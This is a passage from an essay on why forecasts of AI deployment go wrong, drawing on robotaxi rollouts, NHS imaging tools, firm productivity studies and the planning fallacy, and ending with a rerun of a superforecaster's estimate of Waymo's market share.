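Here E is measured productivity growth minus true growth. Unmeasured investment is a share i of output and grows at rate v, while the assets it has created earn a share c of income and grow at rate k. Suppose that in the early years i is 2%, v is 40%, c is 1% and k is 20%. Measured growth is then 0.6 percentage points too low. If the investment is later still 2% of output but grows at only 5% a year, and the assets earn 4% of income and grow at 10%, measured growth is 0.3 points too high. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting the unmeasured investment related to computer hardware and software would have raised the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure.

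The J-curve is hard to refute in its early years because weak productivity could reflect either hidden investment or a technology that doesn't help much. Direct evidence from firms is more useful. In "The Rise of Industrial AI in America" (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues studied American manufacturers using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first, and older firms declined most. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, but the average adopter may have gained less because this comparison leaves out firms that closed.

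### Do software agents need a new factory?

An AI agent that can use a computer the way a person does might avoid much of this reorganisation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" that companies could bring in such agents like remote employees, without rebuilding their systems around them. He expected the economic effect to arrive rather suddenly, because companies would not yet have finished integrating earlier models when these agents appeared.

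An agent could remove some of the obstacles in the NHS programme. It could fill in 66 versions of the same safety form, compare bids, and gather data from systems that don't connect to each other. It might also operate a hospital's existing radiology software, since agents in the ABRA tests could record lesions accurately when given the correct findings. But it could not add CT slots, accept legal responsibility for a missed tumour or make a committee meet sooner. Agents would save the most time where the work is entirely digital and one manager can approve the change.

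Software development fits that description, and coding assistants reached wide use within a few years. The AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, far faster than most survey respondents had forecast. Outside programming, "Generative AI at Work" (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 customer-support workers. An assistant that suggested replies in their chat software raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%, and the firm didn't need to redesign the job.

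Other evidence suggests that such gains often disappear before they reach a company's results. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" (2025). Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and ruled out effects larger than 1%. Because these workers mostly used chatbots, which respond only when prompted, the result is weaker evidence about agents that finish whole tasks.

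National figures have not settled the question. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average, and argued that the economy was reaching the rising part of the J-curve. One strong year can have other causes, and statisticians often revise such figures. The same month, "Firm Data on AI" by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues reported a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a deployment forecast that can be checked around the end of 2028.

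## Why do forecasters misjudge these factors, and what would make them more accurate?

Most of the forecasters whose forecasts were wrong knew about the obstacles. Google's engineers were simulating unusual road events years before their first launch, and NHS England surely knew that hospitals have approval committees. They still set dates that were too early, so knowing about an obstacle evidently doesn't ensure that forecasters allow enough time for it. Psychologists and forecasters have suggested several reasons, and the cases support some of them much better than others.

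### Too little to extrapolate

Forecasters can predict a benchmark score by extrapolating from frequent, public results, but they rarely have comparable data on deployment. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted real-world effects less accurately than benchmark scores, and it recommends collecting more data on AI use.

Only Waymo, for example, knows how many robotaxi rides it gives nationally, and it chooses when to publish the number. Waymo announced 500,000 rides a week in March 2026, and Alphabet has given no weekly figure on either of its earnings calls since then, according to FutureSearch (2026), a company that uses AI to make forecasts. Outsiders have to guess from state filings and recall notices whether growth has stalled or Waymo has stopped announcing it.

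Thin data alone should make some forecasts too early and others too late. All eight of the well-known self-driving car promises came late, so something else must have biased them. Even with years of data on translator employment, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected twice the growth that followed. Missing data most clearly hurt forecasts by giving forecasters the wrong starting values. The AI Digest survey gave respondents a revenue figure that was months old, and the LEAP expert panel worked from an estimate of AI-assisted work hours that researchers later doubled.

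### Five conditions at 80%

Suppose a robotaxi service in a new city needs five things by the end of 2028: software that can handle the streets, permission, enough cars, a depot with a large power supply, and insurance. A forecaster who thinks each is 80% likely may feel confident about the service. But if the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or 33%. To be 80% sure of the service, the forecaster would have to be about 96% sure of each condition.

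People overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will succeed, even when they know the odds of each step. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people two bets. One was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. The other was on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red. Most people preferred the first bet, though it wins 48% of the time and the second wins 50%.

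Tools that had to meet more conditions tended to face longer delays. Free web translation needed little more than software and a browser, and people used it before it was good. The NHS chest tools needed a contract, a connection to each trust's systems and each trust's approval, and most trusts got them more than a year late. AI that reads scans on its own needs nearly all of these plus a change in the law or an insurer's consent, and hospitals hardly use it.

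The same arithmetic helps explain why forecasts of first launches miss by less than forecasts of wide use. A first launch has to succeed in only one place. If each of five cities has a 33% chance of having a service by some date, and the cities are independent, the chance that at least one has it is 86%, and the chance that all five do is 0.4%.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the conditions are independent. A rich company with good software will also find it easier to get permits and insurance, so the conditions tend to hold or fail together, and the true chance lies somewhere between 33% and 80%. Multiplying without accounting for this can make a forecast too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at 2%. Clearing one hurdle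 made the next one easier, and Trump won the nomination.

### Planning one's own work

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the "planning fallacy", the habit of estimating a project's length from its plan while ignoring how long similar projects took. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average. They took 56, a week longer than their average estimate of how long they would need if everything went wrong.

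This describes Herbert Simon, Leon Dostert, Chris Urmson and the NHS officials, who were predicting the timing of their own projects, but not Geoffrey Hinton, who had no imaging product to deliver, or the LEAP experts, who don't run robotaxis. Buehler and his colleagues also asked observers to predict when someone else would finish, and the observers did not share the optimism. So when outsiders predict too early a date, the cause is probably something else.

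Repeated deployments may make forecasters more accurate, at least when the deployments are alike, as Waymo's better record on opening new cities suggests. Repeating a forecast does not by itself improve accuracy, as Elon Musk's yearly promises of unsupervised driving show.

### Promises to investors

A company raising money gains from predicting an early date and usually loses little by missing it. Its claims can also become more definite as they are repeated. Waymo (2025) wrote in December 2025 that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion, and that month its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana told Bloomberg that it would pass that number, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

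The promise about cities is even harder to judge. In its funding announcement, Waymo (2026) wrote of "laying the groundwork" for rides in over 20 additional cities. Hong wrote that the money would help the company expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026. Since the announcement, Waymo has gone from six metropolitan areas to 15 US cities. Anybody who expected 20 openings this year will count that as a clear miss, but "laying the groundwork" is so vague that Waymo has probably met the promise.

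Executives face pressure from investors but are also prone to the planning fallacy, and no case here cleanly separates the two effects. Incentives help explain why company targets are the most extreme, but they can't explain forecasts of early deployment by people with nothing to sell, such as the LEAP experts' 7% robotaxi share for 2027. It is also a mistake to discount everything a company says, since Demis Hassabis's forecast about the Millennium Prize Problem, which panelists dismissed, was nearly right.

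### Mistaking a demonstration for a product

Outsiders usually see little beyond the demonstration. Reporters in 1954 saw a computer translate a few dozen prepared sentences, and Hinton saw how quickly image classifiers were improving, but they didn't see the work that came afterwards. This seems the best explanation for independent forecasts that were too early, although it doesn't explain the NHS case, where officials were buying finished products.

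Forecasters can make the same mistake with current benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that the problems in RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills, are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many jobs at once and millions of lines of code. AI can therefore beat the human experts' score without being able to do their job. Epoch AI also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. It gives revenue as a counterexample, since revenue grew faster than even the optimists expected.

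LEAP has tried to close this gap in how it words its questions. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and tells panelists to consider capabilities, not adoption. A capability counts only if a system does the task about as reliably as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one. The moderate scenario includes a robotaxi that can go anywhere a human driver can, so LEAP treats this as a capability milestone. The share of trips taken by robotaxi is a separate question.

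### Why errors change sign at launch

Before a service launches, forecasters are more likely to overlook a necessary step than to include an unnecessary one. Each overlooked step adds time, so their forecasts tend to be too early. After launch, most of the steps are known, and the main question becomes how fast the service will grow, which people also judge poorly. In a 1975 experiment, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend steeply rising series by intuition, and their answers were far too low. Cautious forecasts made after a launch can therefore be too late.

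The logistic curve described earlier shows how much depends on the growth rate. With a ceiling of 100%, the time needed to go from a share s₁ to a share s₂ is:

t = [ln(s₂ / (1 − s₂)) − ln(s₁ / (1 − s₁))] / r

Waymo's share is now roughly 0.5%, and the LEAP experts' forecast for 2030 is roughly 20%. For these values, the numerator is 3.91. If the share doubles every year at first, r is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the rise takes 5.6 years. If it doubles every 18 months at first, r is 0.46 and the rise takes 8.5 years. Someone who assumed the share would keep rising by half a percentage point a year would expect to wait 39 years.

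Several forecasts fit the change from too optimistic to too pessimistic. The promises made before 2020 were too early. Rodney Brooks, writing before Waymo's launch, expected pick-up-anywhere service eight years later than it came. Paul Christiano lost his 2016 bets on ten cities, but his 2023 forecast, made when there was a service to observe, was close. The AI Digest respondents' revenue forecasts were too low.

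S&P Global (2025) may be another example. It forecasts US sales of about 85,000 autonomous light vehicles in 2035, or 0.5% of the market. Waymo plans to add 16,000 cars in 14 months. If it does, and its yearly purchases then grow by about a quarter each year, Waymo alone would reach S&P Global's figure for the whole country.

Waymo's ride count shows that the pattern does not always hold. Weekly rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. Repeating that fivefold growth would have produced more than three million by November 2026. Adding the same number of rides each month, a method that would be expected to underestimate exponential growth, gives about 580,000, which is within FutureSearch's estimate of 550,000 to 700,000. Company targets have also remained too early after launch, as Waymo's target of a million rides a week shows.

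Deployment also varies by location. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) cites data that put Waymo's share of San Francisco's ride-hailing market at 27%, when its national share was about 0.27%. If the national share doubled every year, it would take roughly seven years to reach 27%.

### Will capable agents speed up adoption?

Forecasters disagree about whether these delays will apply to the next generation of AI. "AI as Normal Technology," a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the main case that they will. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, but expect its effects to take decades because there are limits to how fast people, firms and institutions can change. They argue that users in safety-critical work will keep demanding evidence from real use, which laboratory tests can't provide. One of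 their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool made by Epic, a medical-records company. It did well in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases and sent doctors many false alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect models to improve but claim that the later stages set the pace, so better models don't refute this argument. They also expect that, as machines take over tasks, more of people's work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

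The main counterargument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of agents that work like a "remote employee". An electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, but an agent that writes software and reads manuals can do some of its own installation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that AI would spread much faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. He sells the product, so his forecast belongs with the company targets. Even if agents don't fit into old firms, new firms built around AI could take customers from those that reorganise slowly.

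Forecasters who expect fast deployment can point to coding assistants, which spread quickly, while those who expect slow deployment can point to hospitals and roads, where adoption has been slow. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much of the delay comes from work that an AI agent could do.

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described some common ground with the AI 2027 forecasters in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until a far stronger general system exists, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about forecasting capability.

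Experts on the LEAP panel lean towards expecting AI to be as important as electricity by 2040, but they remain uncertain. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's importance, the share whose likeliest answer was "technology of the century", electricity's level, rose from 38% to 53% among those who answered both times. But experts on average also gave a 24% chance that AI will be as important as agriculture and an 11% chance that it will change the fate of the planet. Even matching electricity by 2040 would mean AI spreading fast, since American factories took about four decades to become half electric and 2040 is only 18 years after ChatGPT's release.

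### Remedies, and whether they work

Splitting a forecast into stages has some experimental support. In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found that people who first listed the parts of a task, such as the people on a holiday shopping list, gave longer and less biased estimates of how long it would take. Someone forecasting an AI service can similarly estimate separate dates for the test, the permit, the launch and reaching a given market share. The probability of each stage should assume that the earlier stages succeeded. Nate Silver would have avoided his 2% estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination if he had done this.

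LEAP asks its panelists which of eight barriers, including unreliability, regulation, cost and integration, experts will say in 2030 had significantly slowed adoption compared with what people expected in 2025. The answers will show which obstacles panelists blame, but not how many months of delay each one caused.

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is to use a reference class, a set of similar past projects whose outcomes are known. Kahneman described how he and his colleagues, while writing a textbook, estimated that they needed about two more years. One of them then recalled that around 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The group continued anyway and took eight years to finish.

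In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared forecasting methods on 56 completed projects, mostly in construction. Reference class forecasting, which bases a forecast on the outcomes of past projects, was the most accurate method for both cost and duration, provided the past projects were similar enough. In tournaments on world politics, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training, including advice to look for comparison classes, made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate.

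Choosing the reference class is the hard part for AI. Todd Litman's comparison of self-driving cars with earlier vehicle technologies gives far later adoption dates than the optimists' comparison with smartphones. Neither class clearly fits robotaxis, which are vehicles but which customers adopt by downloading an app. A narrower class is often safer. For example, the rollout of the last NHS imaging tool is better evidence about the next one than the spread of electricity is.

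Leading indicators, such as fleet size, permits or miles driven, change before the outcome does. They are useful but easy to misread. FutureSearch reports that Waymo's driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million a week in the second quarter of 2026 to 6 million in late November, while its fleet grew by 16%. A forecaster who inferred that rides had also risen by half could be wrong, because Hubbard found that in California miles rose by 18% in the third quarter while rides fell. It is sensible to check an indicator against the outcome in one place, as Hubbard's data allow, before using it for the whole country.

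A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will follow if some other event happens first. Such forecasts suit the normal-technology dispute because they separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects. In a pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI progress would speed up, and what society would look like, given several hypothetical results. In 2026 LEAP asked forecasters to predict major harms under different scenarios of AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). There is little evidence yet that conditional forecasts are accurate, and most will never be tested, because organisers can score only those whose condition comes true.

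### A superforecaster's sum, rerun

Dan Mayland used several of these remedies when he forecast the robotaxi share, and he explained his steps to the Forecasting Research Institute. The LEAP question covers trips in vehicles at level 4 autonomy or above, so he first checked whether the definition of that level was likely to change. He then checked that the organisers had calculated the starting share the same way they would calculate the result, and considered whether Tesla and others would publish figures as openly as Waymo.

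Next he compared the spread of other technologies and judged that robotaxis were near the start of the steep part of the S-curve. A Goldman Sachs analysis and Waymo's own figures suggested that rides were doubling every year. The organisers had put the starting share at 0.27% for late 2024. Three doublings give his published median of 2.2% for 2027, and six give his median of 17.3% for 2030.

Finally, he ran a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why. If his forecast proved too low, he thought the likely reason would be loose regulation combined with Musk turning existing Teslas into robotaxis. If it proved too high, the reason might be an accident followed by a regulatory backlash. He noted that a single year of flat growth would change the result greatly.

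He did not mention that the starting share was misdated. The organisers dated it to the last quarter of 2024 but calculated it from the 250,000 weekly rides that Waymo reported in April 2025. The table uses the corrected date, then repeats the calculation with late-2026 data, assuming that Waymo gives 600,000 rides a week at the end of 2026, or 0.63% of the American market if it stays the same size. The reruns use mid-year values and a ceiling of 100%.

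| Calculation | Share in 2027 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland's forecast | 2.2% | 17.3% |
| The same doubling, with 0.27% dated April 2025 | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| 0.63% at the end of 2026, then doubling yearly | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.63%, growing 1.7-fold a year, Waymo's average since April 2025 | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.63%, growing 1.5-fold a year, its recent rate in California | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Waymo meets its fleet plan for 2027, then doubles yearly | 1.3% | 13% |

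The wrong date accounts for about half of Mayland's figures, and slower growth accounts for much of the rest. His pre-mortem had named a plausible cause of slower growth, a backlash. The freeway pause that Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* followed such a backlash, but growth had slowed months earlier.

These reruns cover only Waymo. For Mayland's 2.2% forecast to be right with Waymo at 0.9%, the other operators would have to average about 1.2 million rides a week during 2027, twice Waymo's current number. He was far more cautious than the median expert, but his forecast for that year will probably still be too high. The range for 2030 is too wide to make a similar judgment. Sherwood News reports that JPMorgan's analysts expect Waymo to have 7% of the US market by then, almost exactly what it would reach by doubling every year from today, and think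 its share could be higher.

The next announcement may not help much. FutureSearch's median forecast for the weekly rides that Alphabet will report early in 2027 is 650,000, with a 10% chance of fewer than 510,000 and a 10% chance of more than 880,000. The low end reflects the possibility that management will repeat "over half a million". At the three growth rates in the table, Waymo would provide between about 735,000 and 850,000 rides a week by the middle of 2027, a range too narrow for a round number to show which rate is right. The fleet plan would require about 1.2 million.
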